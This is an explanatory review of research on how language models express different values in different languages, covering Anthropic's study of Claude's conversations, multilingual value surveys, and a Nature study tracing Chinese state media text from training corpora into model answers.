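In either case, the figure doesn't measure how much of an answer appears somewhere in the training text. Correct and incorrect answers had almost the same overlap, which the researchers take as a sign that copying doesn't explain the model's successes. But the same limit applied to both groups, so it could have hidden a difference. The location of the matches is also inconclusive. About 86% of the matched tokens were in the step-by-step reasoning and only 1% were in the decision, but the decision was usually a single digit, so it had hardly any text to match.

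Nearly all of OLMo 2's pretraining text comes from DCLM, a collection of English web pages. DCLM supplied over 90% of the matching documents for English answers, which is roughly its share of the pretraining text. It supplied 72 to 78% for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, about 51% for Chinese, and only 18% for Russian. Many of the other matches for Chinese answers came from a collection of computer code, perhaps from comments. For Russian answers, unusually many came from midtraining and post-training data.

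Farid and colleagues suggest two reasons for such differences. Post-training data may contain relatively more text in some languages, or its worked explanations may resemble the model's answers more closely. In the second case, a match with post-training data would reflect an answer's style more than the source of its moral content. The Russian figure is also based on only 194 answers.

Many of the most frequent English sources discuss ethics, including a textbook chapter on ethical decision-making, an online debate about utilitarianism and a Christian pastor's blog. But these sources may not have shaped the model's judgements. The prompts mention theories such as utilitarianism, so the answers use the same terms and match pages about those theories. Some matched phrases just repeated the prompt or belonged to the required answer format.

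### Why matches are usually in the same language

Most matching documents with a web address were in the same language as the answer. The share was about 97% for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish, and even higher for Arabic, Hindi and Russian. At first sight, this suggests that the model draws on Chinese writing when it reasons about morality in Chinese.

But a tool that searches for exact strings could hardly produce any other result. A Chinese sentence can match only a document that contains the same Chinese characters, and most such documents are in Chinese. If OLMo had learned all its moral reasoning from English text and only enough Chinese to translate it, OLMoTrace would still find Chinese documents, because it would match the translated wording and miss the English sources. The high percentages are therefore consistent both with a model that learned its moral reasoning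 separately in each language and with one that learned it in English and uses it in every language.

The method partly explains the exceptions too. A Chinese answer can match an English page because the answer contains English names or technical terms, or because the page quotes a Chinese sentence. Most of the ten pages that matched Arabic answers most often were in English, including a blog about Lebanese politics. Such a match could show where the model saw an Arabic phrase, but not whether the English text around it affected the model's moral judgement.

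## Measuring values across languages in finished models

The training text of models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini is secret, so researchers can study only the models' answers. They have either studied what a model writes in real conversations or given it the same survey questions in several languages.

### Four axes from 300,000 conversations

For *Claude's values across models and languages*, Anthropic sampled 309,815 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. In each conversation, the user had given Claude a subjective task, one with no single right answer, such as advising on a conflict with a friend. Anthropic sampled roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of a model (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7) with one of the 20 most common languages.

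Huang and colleagues had earlier found 3,307 values in Claude's replies. Anthropic merged those with similar meanings into 339, and Sonnet 4.6 marked each one as present or absent in every conversation. It also labelled the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed, so that Anthropic could adjust for them. Anthropic then used a statistical method to find values that tend to occur together. For example, a reply labelled "warm" is often also labelled "encouraging", and less often "rigorous". The method built axes from these patterns and gave each conversation a position on every axis.

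| Axis | Typical values at each end | Where the languages differ most |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation; harm reduction | Most deference in Arabic, most caution in English |
| Warmth or rigour | Encouragement; accuracy | Most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, most rigour in English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance; compliance | Depth in English, brevity in Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Intellectual humility; results orientation | Candour in Dutch, execution in Indonesian |

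Responses in Hindi and Arabic showed warmth through polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas, while responses in English and Russian showed rigour by challenging assumptions, correcting details and asking for evidence.

The four axes capture about 15% of the variation that remains after the adjustments, compared with about 1% if the 339 labels were unrelated and equally variable. But most of the variation in Claude's expressed values lies outside these axes, and languages could differ there too. The axes also overlap. Accommodation and respect for preferences each count towards both deference and brevity, so Claude's leanings in Arabic on those two axes may partly reflect the same labels.

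### Differences between languages and between models

Anthropic measured how far each model's average lies from the overall average, in standard deviations. Sonnet 4.6's average was 0.14 towards deference and Opus 4.7's was 0.24 towards caution, a gap of 0.38. If positions on the axis follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical. Anthropic describes the differences between models as small relative to the variation between conversations.

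The paper's text describes the direction of the differences between languages and which axes vary most, but doesn't give figures like those for the models. The models were furthest apart on deference or caution (0.38) and depth or brevity (0.37), and closer on warmth or rigour (0.27). The languages varied least on deference or caution and depth or brevity, and most on warmth or rigour and candour or execution. Switching from English to Hindi is therefore not much like switching from one Claude model to another. One possible reason is that whatever made Opus 4.7 more cautious had a similar effect in every language, while warmth depends more on each language's text or conversational norms.

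Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as leaning furthest towards rigour, but the figures for the other two models suggest otherwise. The three models' positions on an axis should average about zero. Sonnet 4.6 leaned 0.17 towards warmth and Opus 4.6 leaned 0.10 towards rigour, so Opus 4.7 should lean only about 0.07 towards rigour, less than Opus 4.6.

Each language has about 15,500 conversations, enough to detect a lean of 0.02 standard deviations. A statistically clear difference between languages may therefore be too small for a user to notice.

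Bias in Sonnet 4.6's labels is a more serious concern. The Decoder reports that Anthropic reviewed some of the labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. But a translated reply tends to keep the manner of the original, so the test could miss a bias that appears only with polite phrases Claude uses when writing directly in Hindi.

Anthropic says it doesn't know which properties of its training data cause the differences, or how many of the differences are desirable. It didn't adjust for the user's age, profession or country, all of which it lists as possible influences.

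### The same survey in eight languages

When researchers ask a model the same survey questions in several languages, the results depend on the translations. Farid and colleagues mostly used machine translation. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) instead takes its questions from the European Values Study, a large survey of the public that people had already translated. Its dataset, the Multilingual European Value Survey, has 142 questions in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

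The researchers used the 24 questions that offer five graded answers, such as "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". To test how much trivial changes affect the model's answers, they prepared 5,760 versions of each question, combining the eight languages with all 120 possible orders of the answers, two ways of labelling them (letters or numbers) and three ways of ending the prompt. They treated the model's most probable label as its answer.

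Over thirty open-weight models answered the first ten questions. Only seven gave their most common answer more than 40% of the time on average, twice the rate expected from random choice. The others answered too inconsistently for a meaningful comparison across languages. The seven, all post-trained assistants with 7 to 72 billion parameters, then answered the remaining 14 questions.

Labat and colleagues measured the influence of language with mutual information, which is how much less uncertain an answer becomes once the language is known:

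influence of language = H(answer) − H(answer, given the language)

H is the entropy, in bits. It is zero if the model always gives the same answer and 1.58 if it chooses "agree", "neutral" and "disagree" equally often. Suppose a model agrees with every version of a statement in four languages and disagrees with every version in the other four. Its answers have an entropy of 1 bit, but knowing the language removes all uncertainty, so the influence of language is 1 bit. If the model agrees with half the versions and disagrees with the other half in every language, the entropy is still 1 bit but the influence of language is zero.

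The table gives averages over the 24 questions, with the five answers grouped into agree, neutral and disagree.

| Model | Share of its most common answer | Entropy of answers (bits) | Influence of language (bits) | Influence of answer order (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 0.84 | 0.187 | 0.211 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 73% | 0.86 | 0.276 | 0.238 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64% | 1.15 | 0.199 | 0.227 |
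| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70% | 1.05 | 0.238 | 0.258 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69% | 1.06 | 0.353 | 0.260 |
| Mistral Nemo | 65% | 1.10 | 0.214 | 0.209 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 1.09 | 0.258 | 0.261 |

Language accounts for a sixth to a third of the variation in these models' answers, while the choice between letters and numbers accounts for almost none.

Labat and colleagues conclude that language is more informative than answer order in all seven models, but this conclusion depends on a correction. In uncorrected bits, order has slightly more influence in four of them. There are 120 orders and only eight languages, so each order has few answers and will seem to matter a little by chance. The researchers therefore divide by a quantity that is larger for variables with more possible values. For Llama 3.1 70B, this reduces the figure for order from 0.211 to 0.050 and the figure for language from 0.187 to 0.082.

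That correction looks too strong. By a standard approximation, chance would add only about 0.03 bits to the figure for answer order. Subtracting this amount leaves the effects of language and answer order about equal in three models, and the effect of language larger in the other four. The effect of language is therefore real, but a study that asked each question once per language, with the answers in a single order, could easily mistake one effect for the other.

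### Questions that divide the languages and questions that don't

The averages hide large differences between questions. In all eight languages, all seven models most often rejected the idea that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. They also nearly always agreed that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, and that they would give part of their income to prevent pollution. For each statement, the only exception was a neutral answer from Qwen 2.5 7B in one language.

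Answers differed much more between languages on questions about work and family. Language had the most influence, at 0.56 bits, on answers to the statement that people need a job to develop their talents fully. Qwen 2.5 72B mostly agreed with it in three languages, was neutral in four and disagreed in one. Language had the next most influence on the statements that caring for a seriously ill parent is mainly the adult child's duty, that work should always come first, and that having children is a duty to society. Even on these statements, many of the differences were between a neutral answer and either agreement or disagreement. Llama 3.1 70B most often agreed with the statement about caring for parents in all eight languages.

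Labat and colleagues suggest that post-training may explain the pattern. Developers train assistants to avoid harmful answers, including discriminatory ones, which could make the answers on gender and homosexuality the same across languages. They have less reason to train a particular view on whether work should come before leisure. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it. They also mention incomplete alignment between languages as a possible cause.

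Human translation doesn't remove every difference in the questions. The English version asks whether employers should prefer British people to immigrants, and it has four other questions about groups living in Great Britain. The versions for other countries name those countries instead, so a model that gives different answers in French and English may be responding to the country named rather than the language. Labat and colleagues also used only one wording per language. A study would need several paraphrases in each language to separate the effect of the language from the effect of a particular wording.

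### Comparing the answers with public opinion

If a model learned its values from what people write in each language, its answers in that language might resemble those of the people who speak it. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, tested this with ten assistants from American, European and Chinese developers, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They used 39 questions from the World Values Survey and 24 from the Hofstede Values Survey Module, which grew out of research on employees of an international company. Fluent speakers checked and corrected the prompts in 11 languages. The researchers paired each language with one country, such as Portuguese with Brazil and Arabic with Egypt, and collected 332,640 responses.

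Without further instructions, the models sometimes answered as a person and sometimes as a machine. GPT-4 rated leisure either "very important" or "not at all important", explaining in the second case that an AI needs no leisure time. The researchers left these responses out of the main analysis and compared three other kinds of prompt. One asked in the local language for the perspective of "a human". The other two named a nationality, one in the local language and the other in English.

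| Prompt | Spread across countries | Match with human differences, World Values Survey | Match with human differences, Hofstede | Match with the target country's overall answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Local language, nationality named | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| English, nationality named | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the country averages divided by their mean, averaged over the World Values Survey questions. It was 0.21 for the human respondents. The next two columns give average correlations, which show whether a model's answers rise and fall across countries as people's answers do. The last column gives the correlation between a model's answers to 23 questions and the average answers in the country it was supposed to represent.

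Changing the prompt language moved the models' answers almost as much as naming a nationality did, but mostly not toward the views of people who speak that language. Prompts in Russian matched Russian respondents less well (0.23) than prompts in the other languages did on average (0.33). Naming a nationality in English gave a much better match on the separate questions. The models had evidently learned something about how opinions differ between countries and could use it in English without any cue from the language.

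The models' overall answers resembled those of people in the same few countries, whatever the language of the prompt. Answers to Chinese prompts correlated at 0.81 with those of the German public and at 0.38 with those of the Chinese public. For Arabic prompts, the correlation was 0.69 with Germans and 0.26 with Egyptians. Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan were the closest matches for every model, including the Chinese ones. Japan is in this group partly because Japanese respondents answered many of the questions much as Germans did.

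Rigouts Terryn and Bulté provide the best evidence that differences between models' answers in different languages are modest compared with what those answers share. They describe the answers as fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on some, such as social tolerance. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the spread was 0.59 between countries for people and 0.10 between prompt languages for models. On abortion, the figures were 0.45 and 0.07.

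These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because spread here is the standard deviation divided by the average answer, and the models gave homosexuality consistently high scores. Suppose people average 4 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 2.4, and models average 9 with a standard deviation of 0.9. The spreads are then 0.6 and 0.1, a sixfold difference, although the standard deviations differ by less than a factor of three.

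Models' answers did vary by language on some questions. On the importance of knowing about science in daily life, their answers varied more between languages (0.42) than people's did between countries (0.22). On suicide, the spread was about the same for models and people (0.47 and 0.49). A model that avoids taking sides will also look consistent, so a neutral answer in every language doesn't necessarily reflect a shared value.

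Translation remained a problem even with the official versions. The English survey question is about "having casual sex". The German one is about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic one is about sex outside marriage. People with the same values could reasonably answer these three questions differently.

### English and Chinese prompts

Lu, Song and Zhang found a clearer match between language and culture in *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They gave the same tasks in English and Chinese to OpenAI's GPT and to ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes the tasks and the direction of the results, but not the size of the effects.

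Some tasks measured social orientation, which is whether someone puts individual or collective interests first. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and chose between diagrams in which circles representing a person and their family or colleagues overlapped to different degrees. Other tasks measured cognitive style, for example by asking the models whether someone's behaviour came from their personality or from the situation. In English, both models leaned towards individual interests and analytic thinking, which focuses on logic. In Chinese, they leaned towards collective interests and holistic thinking, which gives more weight to context.

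The difference also appeared when the researchers asked GPT to choose a slogan for an insurance company. It favoured "Your future, your peace of mind" when prompted in English and "Your family's future, your promise" when prompted in Chinese.

This finding is compatible with the weak match between language and public opinion in the survey of 11 languages, because a consistent shift that matches a well-known cultural difference can still leave the overall position unchanged. Individualism was also among the dimensions on which language alone moved the survey answers in the expected direction, with correlations of 0.79 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the average individualism score only fell from 0.30 in English to 0.19 in Chinese, and both scores are on the individualist side of the scale's midpoint of zero.

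MIT Sloan reports that the researchers attribute the shifts to cultural patterns in the training data. Chinese text plausibly emphasises the family more, and an American and a Chinese model shifted the same way, which makes it less likely that one company's choices were responsible. But the answers also moved noticeably towards Chinese patterns when the researchers told the models in English to "assume the role of a Chinese person". A model may therefore treat a Chinese prompt as a sign that the reader is Chinese and adapt its advice, as a consultant would choose a different slogan for a different market.

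### An informal test of newer models

Most of the models in these surveys are now old. The informal post *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, from March 2026, covers GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller model from each company. The models rated sensitive topics in four languages from 0 to 100 for "how important and positive they are for society", with 20 samples per topic and language.

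When prompted in Arabic, the models generally gave lower scores to homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores to Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech changed comparatively little, and the European survey also found little change for gender equality. But both larger models gave homosexuality relatively high scores in Chinese, where one would expect lower scores if they simply reflected public opinion in China.

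The standard deviation of a topic's scores across languages averaged 6.0 points for GPT-5.4, 6.9 for Opus 4.6, and 4.2 for each of the smaller models. The difference between larger and smaller models wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12). Sonnet 4.6 gave almost every topic a score between 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused to answer in all 20 samples. This is a large difference between languages in when the model declines a request, not in how it rates the topics.

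The test is too small to support firm conclusions. As its author points out, translation can change the meaning, and one number can't capture a judgement. "Important" and "positive" also mean different things, since someone may consider religion very important to society but not very positive. Still, the results suggest that differences between languages persisted in the models of early 2026.

### What surveys and conversations measure

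Surveys make a model choose a position from a short list, and researchers can compare its answers with those of real people. But few users ask Claude to rate how justifiable divorce is, and the chosen option may not match what the model would write when answering freely. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté cite research in which the most probable option label disagreed with the written answer more than half the time for some models. They therefore recorded written answers, while Labat and colleagues used probabilities.

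Anthropic's study measures how Claude treats people who ask for help, which surveys miss. It shows much less about Claude's opinions, because none of the four axes concerns a moral or political question. Claude could be warmer in Hindi than in Russian and still give the same opinion on abortion in both. The difference between warmth and rigour can have practical consequences, such as leading someone to overestimate a business plan, even if some readers would call it a matter of style.

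Asking the same question directly and as a request for advice can help connect the two kinds of evidence. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) put 55 items from the World Values Survey to Claude Sonnet in both forms. When the user mentioned a cultural background, Claude changed how it framed the answer but not the position it took. The study varied the user's background rather than the language, but it shows that a model can adapt its manner to a culture without changing its views. A similar experiment in Hindi and Russian could show whether the differences that Anthropic found go beyond manner.

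### Why the answers don't identify the training data

All of these studies observed finished assistants, so they can't separate causes that would produce the same survey answers. For example, an assistant might give more weight to family when answering in Chinese because of Chinese web pages, the examples used to train it in Chinese, or English text about what Chinese readers prefer.

A model's values could come from its training text even if they match public opinion poorly. The people who write web pages in Arabic aren't a random sample of Egyptians, so a model could faithfully reproduce the values in its Arabic text and still differ from Egyptian survey respondents. In smaller languages, much of the text is scripture or machine translation. To test whether a model's values come from its training text, researchers would have to measure the values expressed in that text.

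Researchers also can't simply give the same survey to a model before post-training. In tests by Labat and colleagues, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave its most common answer only 28% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance, and its choices depended mainly on the order of the options. The post-trained version gave its most common answer 63% of the time. If a base model like this shows no stable differences between languages, pretraining may not have produced any, or the model may just not have learned to answer multiple-choice questions yet.

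## Chinese state media traced from training data to answers

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues combined several research designs to follow Chinese state media text from an open corpus to the answers of commercial models. Surveys of finished models can't trace an answer back to its source in this way. The article (*Nature*, May 2026) contains six studies, five about China and one about 37 other countries. They conclude that governments that control the media already influence what language models write, because the text those governments shape ends up in the training data.

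They use "state-coordinated media" to mean news that a state has scripted or selected, and they have two collections of it. The first contains 530,694 articles that Chinese party and commercial newspapers printed between 2012 and 2022 on instructions from the central government. A statistical method picked these out of about ten million articles, so some are probably misclassified. The second contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

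### State text in an open corpus

In study 1, the researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, about 189 million web pages, for passages that also appear in state-coordinated articles. They counted the five-word sequences in each document and calculated how similar the counts were:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times sequence i occurs in the first and second documents. If each contains 100 different sequences and they share 20, the similarity is 20/100, or 0.2, the minimum for a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 86% of them and the other in 95%.

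About 3.1 million pages (1.64%) matched. Pages that mention football or the weather matched at about the same rate. For pages that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the search term.

According to the article, only 0.04% of the pages come from Chinese Wikipedia, making state-coordinated pages 41 times as common. But a page counts as state-coordinated if only some of its passages match, while the Wikipedia figure excludes copies of its text on other sites. When Waight and colleagues matched Wikipedia's text in the same way, they found it in 0.13% of pages. By this measure, state-coordinated text is still about 12 times as common as Wikipedia text.

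Few of the matching pages reprint a whole article. Only 12% come from a known Chinese government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the matching pages. The researchers think most of the other pages match because official wording has spread across the Chinese internet. A match doesn't prove that a page supports the government, since a critic may quote the same wording.

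### Phrases that commercial models have memorized

The training data of GPT and Claude are secret, so study 2 tested whether these models could complete state-coordinated text from memory. The researchers selected 1,000 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. A phrase counted as memorized if turning the model's ending into the real one required editing less than 40% of the characters.

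The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, had memorized between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, at least as high a rate as for the other phrases. Many of the other phrases seem to be standard notices, such as a disclaimer that republishing an article doesn't imply agreement with it, and these should be easier to complete. In a sample of CulturaX, 44% of the openings of the other phrases had only one ending, compared with 6% for the state-coordinated phrases. Predictable wording therefore can't explain why the models did so well on the state-coordinated phrases.

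Many of these phrases are slogans, such as a call to strengthen the "Four Confidences" and achieve the "Two Upholds", so a model could have learned them from a school essay or a hostile commentary. The researchers therefore also tested three-sentence passages chosen at random from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed. They list 50 that a model completed closely enough to count as memorized. These completions are better evidence that the training data included the articles themselves, but they don't show whether the articles affected the models' opinions.

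### Adding state news to a model's training

Study 3 tested this effect with continued pretraining. The researchers used Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, and trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX that had little overlap with state-coordinated text, matched only by length

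The researchers saved each model after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000, and fine-tuned all the saved versions and the original Llama 2 on the same set of mostly English instructions. GPT-4o then compared each saved version's answers with the original's on 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese.

GPT-4o rated the new model's answer as more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time after that model had trained on only 6,400 examples of scripted news. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so this training used at most about 3.3 million tokens. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Answers about other countries changed much less, so the models hadn't just become more positive about everything.

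After 64,000 examples, the models gave these answers when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy:

| Added text | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

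When asked whether local elections in China are fair, the model trained on ordinary web pages answered yes and wrongly added that China has a multi-party system. The answer from the model trained on other state-controlled news was more critical and mentioned that candidates need government approval.

The effect of scripted news also carried over to other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, the same order as their token overlap with simplified Chinese. This fits the experiments with planted facts, in which shared tokens helped knowledge pass between languages. English answers also became somewhat more favourable.

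Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions. The effect was weaker when the researchers translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese, so later training can partly offset what a model learns from such text.

The comparison between scripted articles and ordinary state-controlled reporting is the most informative part of the experiment, because both cover similar topics in the same language. The scripted articles made the answers more favourable, perhaps because their wording is consistent. The comparison with web pages is less clear, since many of those pages may not discuss politics.

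The result for ordinary web pages weakens the case that scripted news in particular explains the behaviour of commercial models. If general Chinese text also makes a model more favourable to China's government, Chinese and English answers would differ somewhat even without scripted articles. But the result doesn't weaken the broader claim about state control of the media, because censorship also removes criticism from ordinary Chinese web pages. To test that claim, researchers would need a fourth group of texts, such as Chinese-language political news from Taiwan or from independent publishers abroad.

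The experiment also differs from the way companies train their models. An anonymous referee, whose report *Nature* published with the article, objected that state text is a small part of the Chinese text in a commercial model's training data, and appears alongside neutral and critical writing. Waight and colleagues gave each copy of the model only one kind of text, near the end of training, when text tends to have more influence. They accept that they don't know how closely this resembles commercial training, but reply that state text isn't a small part of the open corpus's text about leaders and institutions, and that they fine-tuned the models afterwards, so state news wasn't the last text they trained the models on.

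### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from similar text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In study 4, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 in both languages the same questions, such as whether Xi Jinping is an autocrat and whether China's National People's Congress is a "rubber stamp". They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese then chose the answer that was more positive about the subject, without knowing which one came from the Chinese question.

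On 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would give. However, they tended to prefer the Chinese version for some of these 191 questions and the English version for others, so the language of the prompt also affected answers about other countries, but not consistently in one direction.

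The researchers then used a larger set of 828 questions about six countries and had a language model judge which answer was more favourable. For questions about China, it chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. In both the Claude and GPT families, the difference between languages was larger in the more capable model. These percentages show how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much. They also don't show which answer was more accurate, since English writing about China has its own slants.

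Answers about Russia and North Korea were also more favourable in Chinese, in 53.5 to 77.8% of comparisons depending on the model. Answers about the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern. The models may also tailor their answers to avoid offending users who appear to be Chinese. That could explain the answers about China, but Chinese state media seem a more likely source of the favourable answers about North Korea, because they often defend other authoritarian governments.

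Study 5 repeated the comparison with real users' questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. Of these, 822 came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 came from the Chinese question-and-answer sites Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

The researchers also estimate that 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, began with a question or request about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, almost half asked the model to write something, such as a school essay, and 30% asked for information or an opinion. The slant can therefore reach users who never ask what the model thinks of the government. The researchers didn't measure whether it changes anyone's mind.

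### Press freedom in 37 countries

Study 6 tested whether the same pattern appears elsewhere, across 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, a condition the researchers call language exclusivity. Most Vietnamese text, for example, should come from Vietnam and reflect conditions there, while Spanish text comes from many countries with different media systems.

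The researchers asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in both English and the national language. They compared the results with scores from Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. For countries with little press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than those in English. For the countries with the most press freedom, including Norway and Sweden, answers in the national language either differed little from those in English or tended to be slightly more critical.

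The researchers checked several other explanations:

- The answers might be more positive about everything in some languages. But when they asked about the United States instead, the link with press freedom mostly disappeared. Models were somewhat more favourable towards China in the languages of countries with less press freedom.
- The pattern might come from the English answers. But it was similar when they compared the national language with Spanish or Chinese, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese.
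- The result might depend on one index. But it held with most of the other measures of censorship and media freedom they tried, and was weaker with a measure of a government's technical capacity to censor.

The result is still a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from Norway and Sweden in other ways. Several of these less free countries have languages with much less text online, so a model's training data could include fewer critical articles even without censorship. People there may also write differently about their governments, out of caution or support.

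Even when most of a language's speakers live in one country, most of its text may come from elsewhere. Tajikistan is one of the 37 countries, but HPLT 3.0 has more Tajik documents from Uzbek web addresses than from Tajik ones. India also meets the condition because most Hindi speakers live there, but much Indian political writing is in English.

The differences were much smaller for questions about leaders than for questions about countries and institutions. Waight and colleagues attribute this to Claude's reluctance to judge politicians. Another likely reason is that the questions covered opposition leaders as well as people in power, and praising the opposition doesn't amount to praising the government.

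### A test with vaccination schedules

If control over text in a language matters, the effect should extend beyond propaganda. In a smaller study, the researchers collected official childhood vaccination schedules from 59 countries. They asked three models, in each country's main language, at what age children should receive a given dose. The questions didn't name the country.

The models gave the American age most often in every language. GPT-4o did so 68.8% of the time, partly because many countries follow the same schedule. Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o was more likely to give the local age if that country had a larger share of the language's speakers. The estimated chance of it giving the local age was 8% for a country with 60% of the speakers and 16.8% for one with 98%.

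The researchers take this as evidence that public health institutions can influence models in the same way as state media. But the language of a question also reveals more about where the user lives when one country has nearly all the speakers. Someone who asks in Icelandic probably lives in Iceland, while someone who asks in Spanish could live in any of about 20 countries. A model that inferred the user's country from the language would produce the same result, even if it had learned every schedule from English text. Naming the country in each question would help distinguish the two explanations.

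### Newer models

All the commercial models in the article were outdated by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated three of the studies on newer ones. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. A panel of six models from different developers judged the answers, so the result no longer depends on a single judge.

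The new tests leave out any question that a model refused to answer in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%, so their results cover only the questions they answered.

DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows why a small difference between languages doesn't mean that a model is neutral. Its Chinese answer about China was the more favourable one in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already very favourable. To compare models directly, *Cross-Model Audit* gives each combination of model and language a strength score, based on a standard formula for ranking players from their matches:

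chance that A's answer is more favourable than B's = A's strength / (A's strength + B's strength)

DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 40 times the strength of the average model, so its answer would be the more favourable of the two about 98% of the time (40/41). The developer's choices may explain much of this, since DeepSeek operates under Chinese regulation.

The link with press freedom also holds in newer models. With China added as a 38th country, Messing, a co-author of the article, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how much more favourable the answers are in the national language than in English. Like the correlation between fact frequency and recall, this one is based on averages, here over about 135 questions per country, so it doesn't show how strongly any one answer will lean. Refusals also matter more here. According to *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused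 a third of the questions, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5.

Messing also reports that newer models have memorized far more of the state-coordinated phrases, as one would expect of larger models. But *Memorization Evidence* lists changes in the method that make the increase hard to measure. The newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. A match anywhere in the reply now counts, so longer replies have more chances to contain one. Comparing state-coordinated and ordinary phrases within each model is more reliable, and newer models still complete the state-coordinated phrases at least as often as the ordinary ones.

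### How reliable the judges are

Language models made most of the judgements in these studies. In the article, GPT-4o compared the GPT models' answers and Claude 3 Opus compared Claude's. Both answers in each comparison came from the same model, so a judge's bias towards its own style wouldn't affect its choice, but the judge could still be wrong about what counts as favourable.

For study 4, the researchers had three people label a sample of the answers and used the majority labels to correct the results statistically, which changed little. In study 6, they got similar results for Claude when GPT-4o was the judge. However, the human labels covered only English and Chinese, not languages such as Turkmen or Nepali. The differences for the Claude models in study 6 were also somewhat smaller when the judge read the answers in the national language instead of English, so part of the apparent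 slant may come from the translation or the judge.

### Whether the six studies add up

The referee who criticised the training experiment also questioned whether the main finding was new or surprising, since language models are known to reproduce biases in their training data. The referee listed three earlier studies with similar results. One found that GPT's knowledge and attitudes differed more between English and Chinese on Chinese political issues than on American ones. Another compared chatbots in Russian, Ukrainian and English, and found large differences in how often they withheld political information or made false claims. The third tested 11 models on tensions between the United States and China, and found that some reversed their position depending on the language or wording of the question.

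Waight and colleagues reply that a slant in one language's text won't necessarily survive in a finished model. All languages share most of the network, and post-training in one language can change behaviour in others. They also suspect that developers train their models towards values that don't favour authoritarian governments. They see their contribution as connecting the difference between languages to a particular source and showing how large the influence is.

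Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* acknowledges that each study has other possible explanations and that none could prove the claim on its own. It argues that state influence on training data explains all six results better than any alternative. For example, a model that adapts to Chinese users could produce the results of studies 4 and 5, but this wouldn't explain why training on scripted news changes answers more than training on similar unscripted news.

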